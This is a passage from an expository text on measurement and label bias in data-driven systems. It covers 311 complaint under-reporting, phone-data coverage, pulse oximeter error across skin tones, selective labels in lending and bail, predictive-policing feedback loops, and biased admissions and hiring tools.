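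Crawford inferred the skew from who owned smartphones and did not compare the app's reports with a survey of the roads. Reich (2013), in *Street Bumps, Big Data, and Educational Inequality*, thought that anyone who knew Boston would see support for Crawford's concern in a map from the app's website, but gave no figures. Later retellings presented Crawford's inference as an observed result. Gent, in *Beware of the gaps in Big Data*, states that the system reported a disproportionate number of potholes in wealthier neighborhoods. The case is good evidence that developers can foresee a skew by considering who owns the device, but it provides little evidence of how large the skew was or whether it ever affected a repair.

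The app did reveal an unexpected problem with residents' complaints, separate from who made them. Most were about potholes, but sunken manhole covers and other metal castings caused far more of the jolts. Moskowitz gives a ratio of about eight castings to one pothole for the employees' test. The Volpe Center's *Mapping Speed Bumps from Your Mobile* (2014), from the US Department of Transportation, puts castings at 35% of detected obstacles and potholes at 8%. According to the City of Boston's *Street Bump*, the city and the utility companies then fixed 1,250 of the worst covers.

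### Few problems or few callers

Complaint lines supply far more data than Street Bump did. More than a hundred North American cities run a line or app, usually called 311, for reporting non-emergency problems, and some use the reports to forecast where rats or potholes will appear. But a street with few reports may have few problems or few people who report them. If residents have a 50% chance of reporting each of the 100 potholes on one street and always report the 50 on another, both streets average 50 reported potholes, and counting for longer does not show which street has more.

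Comparing residents' complaints with an outside measurement can show where problems go unreported. Kontokosta and Hong (2021), in *Bias in smart city governance*, compared complaints in Kansas City, Missouri, with the city's own condition scores for 29,884 stretches of street. Low-income and minority neighborhoods had worse streets and were less satisfied with city services, but they were less likely to report street problems. Residents there tended to save complaints for more serious matters. If the city assigned repair crews using a model trained on those complaints, it would send them away from some of the streets that most needed work.

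Few cities have such scores for every kind of problem. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) estimate reporting rates from the complaints alone, using duplicate reports of the same problem. The first report about a fallen branch shows that the branch exists. After that, the timing or absence of further reports is evidence of how readily people in that place report branches. If reports arrive independently and at a constant rate, the average wait between the first report and the next equals the average wait between the branch's fall and the first report, which can't be observed.

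For incident i, let sᵢ be the time of the first report and eᵢ the time when observation stops. Liu and colleagues stop at the first inspection or repair, or after a fixed period such as 100 days if neither has happened. Let Mᵢ be the number of reports after the first and up to eᵢ. The estimated reporting rate is

λ = Σ Mᵢ / Σ (eᵢ − sᵢ)

which is the number of later reports divided by the total observation time. The average wait before a first report is then 1/λ.

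In an invented example, two districts each have 100 reported fallen branches. Each branch lies in the street for 20 days until a routine cleanup removes it.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Branches with at least one report | 100 | 100 |
| Later reports about those branches | 300 | 60 |
| Total time observed after first reports | 1,500 days | 1,200 days |
| Estimated reporting rate per branch | 0.20 a day | 0.05 a day |
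| Average wait for a first report, if the branch stayed | 5 days | 20 days |
| Chance of any report within 20 days | 98% | 63% |
| Implied number of branches | 102 | 158 |

A model trained on the number of reported branches would treat the districts as equal, although South has about 55% more branches. Calculating the last two rows requires knowing how long a branch lies in the street, but calculating the reporting rate does not.

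The formula leaves out first reports because every branch in the data has one, even where people rarely report. Including them would give rates of 0.27 and 0.13 a day, a twofold difference instead of a fourfold one. The end point also matters, because ending the observation period just before each second report would always give a count of zero.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to requests about street trees in New York and to reports about roads and water in Chicago. They let the reporting rate vary with the type of problem and its location, and removed repeat calls by the same person from the main New York data. People reported problems three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens, even after the researchers accounted for the type and severity of the problem. For whole boroughs the ratio was about two. The first report of a hazardous tree took an estimated 2.2 days in Manhattan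 and 4.3 days in Queens, and the first report of a root or sidewalk problem took 111 and 221 days. People reported faster in New York neighborhoods with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents. They also reported faster in denser neighborhoods, where more people walk past a given tree, but the other differences remained after accounting for density. Some of the demographic patterns differed in Chicago.

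The ratios are more reliable than the exact numbers of days. To fit the New York data, the researchers had to add a term for incidents that attract no further reports whatever the local reporting rate, and about two thirds of incidents fell into this group. The method also works only if the agency logs duplicate reports and witnesses act independently. It suits fallen trees that strangers pass, but not bedbugs in an apartment building, where neighbors talk before anyone calls. New York's parks department has considered using the estimates to schedule inspections based on when a problem probably began instead of when somebody reported it.

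If a city inspects some places regardless of complaints, a model can learn from both inspections and complaints. Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, combined 9.6 million New York complaints of 139 types with about a million inspection results, which covered only five types. They tried to exclude inspections triggered by complaints, because those would have reintroduced the skew in who complains. The combined model's predictions correlated 5.3 times as strongly with inspection results as those of a model that used only complaints.

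Uneven reporting can also undermine a fairness measure. Suppose two districts each have 100 serious problems, and residents report 80 in one and 40 in the other. A system that escalates a quarter of the complaints from each district appears fair, but it escalates 20 problems in one and 10 in the other. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which describes a model for sorting New York complaints, acknowledges this weakness in its fairness term and recommends correcting the complaint rates with the duplicate-report method first.

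### Which voters the phones missed

Location data from phones can have the same problem. Nobody has to decide to make a report, but a person still has to own a smartphone, install certain apps and agree to share a location. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and several cities used data from SafeGraph, a company that counted visits to shops, parks and other places from about 47 million devices. SafeGraph had checked its own coverage by assigning each phone the demographic makeup of the area where it spent most nights, then comparing the national totals with the census, and concluded that its data were well sampled. This method assumes that everyone within an area is equally likely to appear in the data, which is part of what such a check should test.

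Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, looked for places where an official record showed how many people had really come, and who they were. They chose polling places in North Carolina's 2018 general election, because the state's voter files give each voter's age and usually race and show who voted in person on the day. The audit covered 539,607 voters at 558 polling places. For each place the researchers calculated

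coverage = (phones on election day − average for the days before and after) / voters

The subtraction removes people who would have been at the fire station or community center anyway. If 60 phones appeared on election day, an average of 25 appeared on adjacent days, and 700 people voted, coverage would be (60 − 25)/700, or 5%.

Coverage was lower where more voters were over 65 (a rank correlation of −0.14) and where more were non-white (−0.11). To rule out the buildings themselves as the cause, the researchers repeated the calculation for 40 other weekdays, and none produced correlations as negative as election day's. The election-day correlations are weak, partly because the count at any single polling place is noisy. When the researchers pooled the polling places into four groups, much of the noise averaged out and the differences were large. The table compares how a health agency would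 divide supplies, such as masks, based on the phone data and based on the true number of voters.

| Polling places | Share by phone data | Share by voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, whiter | 33% | 25% | +33% |
| Younger, less white | 33% | 35% | −5% |
| Older, whiter | 19% | 18% | +9% |
| Older, less white | 13% | 21% | −37% |

Of 100,000 masks, the older, less white places would get 13,000 instead of 21,000, at a time when older people and several minority groups faced the greatest danger from the virus. Checking age or race alone would understate the shortage, because older places as a whole would get 18% too few masks, and so would less white places as a whole.

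Coston and colleagues note that their result concerns places, not individuals. Older people may be less likely to carry phones that share their location, or they may live in rural areas with poor reception. Either way, the data would mislead an agency deciding where to put a testing site, but a developer who wants to fix the data needs to know which explanation is correct.

### How skin tone affects an oxygen reading

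A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, estimates the percentage of hemoglobin in a patient's arteries that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the skin and measures how much of each gets through. Hemoglobin absorbs the two in different proportions depending on whether it carries oxygen, so the device can convert these measurements into an oxygen reading. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light, especially red light. Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, note that the original tests of these devices did not use a diverse population. A conversion that works for light skin can therefore give inaccurate readings through darker skin.

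A laboratory test of arterial blood measures oxygen more accurately than a pulse oximeter. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli, 2022) compared 218,000 pairs of oximeter and blood-test readings from US intensive care units, with the two readings in each pair taken within ten minutes of each other. The oximeter overstated oxygen by an average of 1.6 percentage points for white patients and 2.6 points for Black patients. Errors of more than ten points occurred in 4.9% of white patients' readings and 8.1% of Black patients' readings.

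Such an error matters in a model only if it changes the predictions. Martins and colleagues tested this with 163,396 pairs of readings from 34,252 intensive care patients. They trained two versions of the same model, using the same patients, labels, other features (age, blood pressure, laboratory results and so on) and division into training and test data. One version received the oximeter's oxygen reading and the other received the blood test's, so any difference in their predictions must come from that reading.

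Among patients whose oximeter overstated oxygen by at least three points, the model identified 63% of cases that ended in death in the hospital when it used blood readings and 59% when it used oximeter readings. The oximeter readings made patients look healthier than they were, so the model underestimated their risk. This also led to fewer false alarms about patients who survived, which raised the model's accuracy in this group. Judged by accuracy alone, the oximeter readings would therefore have seemed the better choice, even though the model missed more deaths with them.

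The experiment found no statistically significant loss for Black patients as a group. The oximeter missed dangerously low oxygen in only 3.8% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. Suppose that 40% of Black patients and 30% of white patients had readings at least three points too high, and that the model's true positive rate fell by four points for those patients and not at all for the rest. The gap between the groups would be only 0.4 of a point, which would be hard to detect among 3,397 Black patients. Race is also only a rough proxy for skin tone. The experiment shows that the sensor's error can make a model miss dying patients, but not how much this adds to racial disparities.

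### When the sensor helps to write the label

In that experiment, the faulty reading was only one of the model's many features. A faulty sensor can do more damage when doctors base a diagnosis on its readings, because the diagnosis may then become a label. This can happen with sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly falters during sleep. Clinics often count a breathing disturbance only if the oximeter shows that blood oxygen fell by at least four percentage points, and they grade the illness by the number of disturbances counted per hour.

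Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes how researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reanalyzed two large sleep studies, identifying breathing disturbances from airflow rather than oxygen levels. The share of these disturbances that met the oxygen criterion was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one study and 20% lower in the other. Scoring based on heart rate showed no comparable difference. In Black participants, severity measured by heart rate was associated with later cardiovascular events or death in both studies, but severity measured by oxygen was not.

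An oximeter that reads too high can understate a fall in oxygen saturation if its error grows as saturation drops. A constant error would cancel out. Patwari and colleagues found that the extra overstatement for Black patients was about 0.9 points at high readings and 1.7 points at lower ones. If the same were true of sleepers, a fall of 4.5 points would look 0.8 points smaller in a Black patient and miss the four-point criterion. This could plausibly explain the gap, though the comparison of scoring methods cannot prove that skin pigment caused all of it.

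Suppose a clinic diagnoses moderate apnea at 15 counted events an hour. A white patient with 16 counted events would be diagnosed, but a Black patient with the same breathing would have about 13 counted and would not be. If a company trained an app on these diagnoses to recognize moderate apnea from breathing sounds, the app would learn that the same sounds indicate moderate apnea in one patient but not the other. This could happen even if the microphone worked equally well for everyone and the developers never handled an oximeter. Testing the app against the same clinic's diagnoses would not reveal the error.

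### Why a correction factor falls short

One possible remedy is to subtract the average extra error from Black patients' readings. Patwari and colleagues tested the equivalent by setting a different alarm threshold for each group to detect oxygen levels below 88%.

| Group and alarm threshold | Low-oxygen cases detected | False alarms among other cases |
|---|---|---|
| White patients, below 88.5% | 30% | 2.5% |
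| Black patients, below 88.5% | 22% | 2.8% |
| Black patients, below 90.5% | 29.4% | 4.0% |

Raising the threshold for Black patients by two points almost equalized detection, but it produced 40 false alarms per 1,000 Black patients without low oxygen, compared with 25 per 1,000 among white patients. No pair of thresholds equalized both the detection and false-alarm rates. The oximeter's errors for Black patients vary more as well as being higher on average, and subtracting a constant lowers the readings without reducing that variation.

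Patwari and colleagues suggest two reasons for the scatter. Melanin weakens the red signal, so random noise makes up more of what reaches the detector. And the category "Black" includes people with very different skin tones, so a single correction will be too large for some and too small for others. Likewise, a model given race as a feature can learn the average error but can't recover information the sensor never captured. For Asian patients, a one-point shift nearly matched white patients' results, though on far less data. Ali Azarbarzin, the sleep study's first author, also rejects thresholds that differ by race and wants measurements that are accurate for everyone.

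### Surveying roads without residents

For complaint data, the equivalent remedy is to collect data by machine instead of relying on residents. Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems* compares 14 years of 311 reports from Jamaica Plain, a Boston neighborhood, with a survey by a vehicle that scanned every street with cameras and lasers. The survey found 4,856 pavement defects, but only 79 of 1,000 sampled reports were within 50 meters of one.

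Some of that mismatch comes from timing, since the city would have filled a pothole from 2015 long before the vehicle came by. Much of the rest arises because the survey and the reports record different problems. Almost two thirds of the defects were cracks, which engineers regard as early signs of decay but residents seldom report. Residents complained about missing signs and illegally parked cars, which a pavement survey does not cover. A city that replaced the reports with the survey would treat neighborhoods more evenly when dealing with cracks but miss the problems outside the survey. The comparison also covers only one, relatively well-educated neighborhood, so it cannot show whether the survey would help poorer ones.

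Phones can also be used to survey roads, if the analysis does not favor places with more phones. In *Infrastructure Inequality*, Currier, Glaeser and Kreindler (2024) used the accelerometers in Uber drivers' phones to measure roads across the United States. Street Bump counted jolts, but they measured how much each phone shook on each trip along a stretch of road, then adjusted for the car's speed and the driver. More traffic therefore makes a street's score more precise without making it worse. They found rougher roads in poorer neighborhoods and in those with more Black residents. They estimate that discomfort and lost time cost a household that drives 3,000 miles a year on local roads $450 more in a predominantly Black neighborhood than in a predominantly white one.

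Coverage remains a weakness. The researchers excluded any stretch of road with fewer than 50 trips in the month they studied, so places that Uber drivers rarely visit are left out. Surveys from existing street photographs have a similar gap, because Google's images are older in some neighborhoods than in others, as *Street View for Whom?* (2025) reports.

Better measurements also don't guarantee better decisions. When Currier and colleagues checked which roads 11 large cities had later resurfaced, roughness weakly predicted resurfacing in New York, Denver and Philadelphia and had no relationship with it in the other eight. They also calculated which roads a city would repair if it went by roughness and traffic, but they measured traffic by Uber use, so a city that adopted this rule would again give priority to streets where more people use an app. The City of Boston's *StreetCaster* has since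 set out a more direct approach for sidewalks, with a plan to build and repair them where the need is greatest and to change how the city handles residents' requests.

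## Checking which cases ever received an outcome

A data set can describe every applicant accurately and still lack many of the outcomes a model has to learn to predict. A lender has income and debt figures for every loan applicant, but it learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because an earlier decision determined which cases have one. Judges likewise learn whether defendants return to court only for those they release, and a welfare office such as Amsterdam's finds errors only in the claims it investigates.

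You can check for this by asking what somebody had to do before anyone could record the label. Sometimes you will find that outcomes are missing. In other cases, such as crimes that police discover on patrol, officials may have watched one group much more closely than another and so recorded too many outcomes for it.

### Applicants the lender refused

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 600 in each group would repay. The lender approves 500 applicants from group A and 250 from group B, and 80% of the borrowers in each group repay.

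| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 400 | 200 |
| Approved, defaulted | 100 | 50 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 200 | 400 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 300 | 350 |
| Correct decisions among borrowers | 80% | 80% |
| Correct decisions among all applicants | 70% | 55% |
| True positive rate among all applicants | 67% | 33% |

The lender has outcome records only for the first two rows, where the groups look the same. Among all applicants, it approved two thirds of the people in group A who would have repaid but only one third of those in group B.

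Measuring the equal opportunity gap on borrowers alone can't reveal this. The lender approved every borrower, so the true positive rate among borrowers is 100% in both groups, however unfair the approvals were. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that equal accuracy or equal repayment rates among accepted people don't guarantee equality in the whole population either. They warn that an algorithm rewarded for closing the gap among accepted people can learn to accept people who make the groups look alike, which hides the gap in the whole population.

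The lender knows that it approved half of group A and a quarter of group B, because counting approvals doesn't require outcomes. But it can't tell whether group B's applicants were worse risks. Its true positive rate for group B was 100% if none of the 750 people it refused would have repaid, and 21% if all of them would have. For group A the range is 44% to 100%, so the records are consistent with a large gap between the groups in either direction. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops statistical methods for determining how much such records can show about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

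A tempting shortcut is to predict the missing outcomes and treat the predictions as labels. Valdrighi and colleagues show how this distorts the comparison of repayment rates. Let r be the share of a group that the lender refused, and ε the average error of the predictions for those people. Then

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

where the subscripts stand for the two groups. In the example, 53% of the people refused in group B would have repaid. If the model predicts 33%, and makes no such error for group A, group B's estimated repayment rate falls by 0.75 × 20 points, from 60% to 45%. The lender would then measure a 15-point difference in creditworthiness between two groups that don't differ. The error matters more for group B because the lender refused more of its members.

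### Twice the patrols, twice the records

Police records can have the opposite fault. Suppose that two districts each have 1,000 cases of drug possession a year, and that each patrol discovers 5% of the cases in its district. If the first district has one patrol and the second has two, police will record 50 cases in the first and about 100 in the second. A model trained on these records would rate the second district twice as risky, and ten more years of such data would increase the model's confidence in that rating without correcting it.

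The problem is worst for offenses that nobody reports. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), which discusses a knife-crime model used by West Midlands Police in England, singles out offenses that officers discover themselves, for example by stopping and searching people. A burglary victim may call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Records of burglary therefore depend more on who calls, as with potholes and fallen trees. (Whether an arrest is a good stand-in for an offense is a separate question about labels.)

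Police patrols are uneven. In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2025) identified nearly 10,000 likely patrol officers in 21 large US cities by looking for phones that traveled from a home to a police station, around the city and back. Officers spent 3.6% more time in neighborhoods where the share of Black residents was ten percentage points higher. A disparity remained after the researchers accounted for income, education, homicides and other characteristics. In the six cities with suitable arrest data, where officers spent their time accounted for more than half of the higher arrest rate in neighborhoods with larger shares of Black residents. The rest came from more arrests per hour of police presence. This suggests that a model trained on arrests would partly learn where officers had been, although a statistical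 breakdown doesn't prove that moving the patrols would remove half of the arrest disparity.

### How records and patrols reinforce each other

The skew can sustain itself once police use the records to plan patrols. Suppose two districts have the same number of offenses, but past patrols recorded 60 in East and 40 in West. The software rates East as riskier, so commanders send more officers there. Those officers discover more offenses, and the new records go into the next training set.

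The effect on later records depends on how the police act on the ratings. If they divide patrols in proportion to the records, the next 100 discoveries will split about 60 to 40, and East will still have 60% of the total, so the original error will neither grow nor be corrected. If they send every patrol to the district with the most records, all of the next 100 discoveries will come from East, and its share of the total will rise to 80%.

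Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for this effect in Oakland, California. They applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a large seller of predictive policing software, to the city's police records of drug crime. In this algorithm, each crime temporarily raises the predicted risk of another nearby. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's.

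The survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city and among racial groups. But the police records were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the existing records for each day of 2011 and found that, even without feedback, it would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. To study feedback, they then increased the number of crimes observed in targeted places by 20% and added the extra crimes to the data for later days. As they did so, the algorithm's confidence that crime was concentrated in those places rose steadily.

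Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home and that PredPol does not predict drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. She had chosen drug crime because a survey offered an independent comparison. The feedback result depends on the 20% that the researchers assumed, but not on where drug users live.

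### An urn with red and black balls

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the process as an urn containing a red ball for each past record in one area and a black ball for each in another. Every day the police draw a ball, go to the matching area and put the ball back. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same color.

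If the two areas have equal crime rates, the system does not learn this. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black, the share will probably settle within about ten points of 60%. If it starts with one of each, every share is equally likely.

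If the crime rates differ at all, the process ends with every patrol in the area with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and 11% in the other, where patrols should be split almost equally. However, the end state their theorem describes may be very far off. Starting from 100 records in each area, the area with the 11% chance would need roughly 200,000 records before it received two thirds of the patrols. A system that discards old records can shift much faster.

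Crimes that residents report also restrain the process, because residents of both areas report crimes wherever the police go. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the result. They estimate 3.69 daily incidents of drug use in the Oakland area with the most police records and 2.82 in the area with the second most, so the first should get 56.7% of patrols. With those figures, the formula gives the following shares.

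| Weight on crimes police discover | Weight on crimes residents report | Long-run share of patrols in the first area |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 56.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

With equal weights, the error is only about three points. The extreme result occurs only when a system relies almost entirely on what its own patrols find. The formula also assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate, but they often don't. A simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues found that models trained only on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where people report less.

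Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discoveries from each area in proportion to how often the police visit it. Suppose patrols go to one area on 900 days and to another on 100, and find a crime on one in ten visits to each. They produce 90 records from the first area and 10 from the second. Keeping a tenth of the first area's records and nine tenths of the second's leaves nine from each. Reports from residents don't need to be discarded this way. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the correction brought the predictions close to the correct ratio on average, though they remained noisy. It requires that the police know where patrols went and that a patrol be equally likely to notice an offense in either area.

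### What happened when police used the software

A simulation can show that a feedback loop follows from certain assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold for a real police force. In the urn model, patrols never deter crime, officers always go where the predictions send them, and nothing else brings them to a neighborhood. The Markup (2021) pointed out that no police force had actually received the predictions in the Oakland study.

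Researchers who ran later simulations also disagree about the cause. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues produced feedback loops from random crime data and concluded that the choice of algorithm could create bias by itself. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, doubt that conclusion. Only ten areas could receive patrols in Chapman's simulations, so some areas would have got more attention even if the algorithm had rated all of them equally. No hotspots formed when Chapman's team removed the feedback.

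Semsar and colleagues simulated Baltimore for 300 days. Older hotspot maps, which mark places with many past crimes, also produced feedback loops. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate than the maps over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer one. In some versions, the excess patrols went to white neighborhoods. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the city and its records, and a result from Oakland may not hold in another city.

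The most direct test of arrests was a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas without knowing whether the algorithm or a human analyst had chosen them. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the algorithm's days and the analyst's days. Arrests inside the target areas about doubled on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime. The study came from PredPol's founders, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

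This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests noticeably more skewed than the analysts did. It can't show that either was fair, because both could have inherited the same bias. It is also a weak test for a feedback loop, because the two kinds of day alternated at random in the same divisions, so a distortion that built up in the records over several months could have affected both. The algorithm also used records of burglaries and car thefts, which usually come from victims' reports rather than police patrols. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if police feed such a system data on arrests, or on offenses that officers can choose whether to pursue.

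*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) comes closer to observing feedback. In November 2019, a US jurisdiction with more than a million people changed the crimes that PredPol used to choose its target areas. The software kept calculating the old targets but stopped sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without instructions to patrol.

Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas per shift, from an average of 9.3. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5, perhaps because officers were there to hear them. Recorded traffic incidents also seemed to rise, but the evidence for that is weaker. Since deterrence reduced some records and the officers' presence increased others, Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on which crimes go into the model. PredPol used gunshot calls and several of the serious crimes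 but not traffic incidents. The fall in serious crime was at least five times as large as the rise in gunshot calls, so feedback there probably weakened the predictions more than it reinforced them.

That doesn't make the patrols fair. Arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people without a comparable fall among Black people. Jabri also had no data on where officers actually went, because the jurisdiction did not record it. Without that data, police could not apply the urn model's correction either.

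### When a model's output becomes training data

A similar loop can form when developers train a new model on text or labels that an older one produced. Text generators often produce likely wording even more often than it appears in their training data. Suppose 10% of a collection of human writing is in a minority dialect, so the odds against the dialect are 9 to 1. If a model trained on this collection raises those odds to the power of 1.2, they become about 14 to 1, and only 6.7% of its output is in the dialect. If later models skew the odds in the same way, a second model trained only on the first one's output would produce 4.1%, and a third trained only on the second one's output would produce 2.2%.

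Rare patterns can disappear even if a model has no such preference. A phrase that occurs once in 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of missing from the next 1,000, and a model trained only on those 1,000 cannot learn it. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that rare material disappeared when they trained each model on the output of the one before. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, also from 2024, Sierra Wyllie, Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot found that minority groups' representation could shrink over generations of models even if the original data were unbiased.

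These experiments are most worrying for developers who replace human data with generated data. Keeping the original examples in every training set gives each new model another chance to learn the rare patterns. As with patrols, developers have to know which records the system itself produced. A lender has the same problem on a smaller scale if it fills in missing repayment outcomes with predictions and later trains on them.

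### Ways to obtain the missing outcomes

The most reliable way to learn about refused applicants is to lend to a random sample of them. In the example above, the lender could approve 75 of the 750 people it refused in group B. About 40 (53%) would repay, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That would narrow the possible range of group B's true positive rate from 21–100% to about 29–39%. If the lender earns $200 on each repaid loan and loses $500 on each default, the sample would cost it about $9,500, compared with a profit of $45,000 on its 750 ordinary loans. The loans would also damage the credit records of the 35 people who default.

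The method depends on staff choosing at random and treating the sampled borrowers like any others. In welfare fraud or policing, a random audit means investigating people nobody suspects, and most of these investigations find nothing. If 2% of claims contain errors, checking 500 random claims will find about ten with errors. Random decisions about bail or medical treatment may be too dangerous.

A cheaper alternative is to explore by giving everyone some chance of acceptance but better risks a higher chance. Analysts can then weight the accepted cases to represent the refused ones. If a lender accepts one in 20 applicants of a certain type, each accepted applicant counts as 20. The weights fail if the lender never accepts that type, and they become unstable if it hardly ever does. They can also mislead if a loan officer chose the accepted applicant for a reason missing from the data, such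 as a reassuring interview. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* warns that standard corrections for sample selection often fail with selective labels, even if the data include everything the decision maker knew.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested exploration in a simulated lending market, where a borrower's credit score rose after repayment and fell after default. Three existing fairness methods that measured gaps only on accepted borrowers ended with gaps in true positive rates of 30 to 41 points, and a lender that only maximized profit had a gap of 38. The researchers' method, which accepts more uncertain applicants so that the accepted and refused populations stay similar, reduced the gap to 3 points. Each simulated lender started with 1,000 units of money. The profit maximizer averaged about 1,625 over the simulation and the new method about 1,246, so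 the new method's average gain was 60% smaller.

The method's guarantee holds only if every type of applicant who might be refused had some chance of acceptance. Real lenders often have firm cutoffs, so the researchers also tried a version that refused anyone with less than a 25% chance. The gap was still only 5 points. In a simulation of school admissions, however, neither version got the gap below 12 points. All of these results come from invented rules about how people respond to decisions.

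Where experiments are unacceptable, existing differences between decision makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 70 fail to return. If the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict one did, the 200 extra releases account for 65 of the lenient judge's 135 failures. The strict judge's records have no outcomes for people like these, but the comparison suggests that about a third of them would not have returned. Repeating the comparison for each racial group would show whether the strict judge was detaining lower-risk defendants from one group than from the others.

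*The Selective Labels Problem* uses such differences to test a model, with a method called contraction. Analysts start with the 900 people the lenient judge released and remove the 200 the model rates as riskiest. That leaves 700, as many as the strict judge released. If 55 of them failed to return, compared with 70 of those the strict judge released, the model would have made better choices at the same release rate.

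Contraction requires no new releases, but it does require judges who differ widely in leniency and receive comparable cases. It also needs many cases, especially for separate results by group. It provides no evidence about the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. For such cases, the paper on expert consistency suggests using the experts' own decisions as evidence where they reliably agree. This takes almost no extra work, but it assumes that the experts are right, and any prejudice they share ends up in the labels.

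## Checking what the label measures

Even when every case has a recorded outcome, that outcome may not be the one the model's users care about. Checking this means writing down what they want to predict next to the quantity the label records, then asking whether the difference between the two is the same in every group.

An error often does little damage if it affects everyone equally. If a hospital's billing system overstated every patient's costs by 10%, a model trained on those costs would still rank patients in the right order. If it overstated only white patients' costs, those patients would move up the ranking without being any sicker.

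| What users want to predict | What the label records | Why the difference can vary by group |
|---|---|---|
| Who would do well at medical school | A selection panel's grading of applicants | The panel may mark some groups down |
| Who will be seriously ill next year | Next year's medical costs | Equally sick people may get unequal care |
| Who will commit another offense | Whom the police arrest again | Police make more arrests in some places |

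A panel's gradings are opinions, which can be prejudiced. Medical costs and arrests are real events, but a model trained on accurate records of them can still be wrong about illness and crime. Diagnoses that depend on an oximeter can also fail to measure what they are meant to, as can labels that annotators add later.

### Past decisions as labels

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen of St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, he studied how staff made these choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

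The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. It then lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities regardless of their academic record. Each year, as many as 60 of the school's 2,000 applicants may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

Joe Collier, one of the two lecturers who reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, describes finding its bias in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020). Collier asked the operator to enter one application as a white man's and then as a non-white woman's. The score rose from 19 to 37. Low scores were better, so the man would have had an interview and the woman would not. A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and found nothing wrong.

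The high correlation showed that the program closely reproduced the panel's decisions, but not whether those decisions were good. The school's admissions figures didn't reveal a problem either. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, but nobody knew what share of applicants had such names. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination.

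Franglen wrote the rules by hand, without machine learning. A model trained to predict the panel's gradings could have learned the same penalties, and they would have been harder to find because nobody would have written them down.

Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is a less certain example. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five unnamed people familiar with the project. Amazon began building models to score résumés in 2014, and within a year it realized that the models did not treat men and women equally for technical jobs. The models marked down résumés that included the word "women's" (as in "women's chess club captain") and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the models neutral to those terms but couldn't be sure the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

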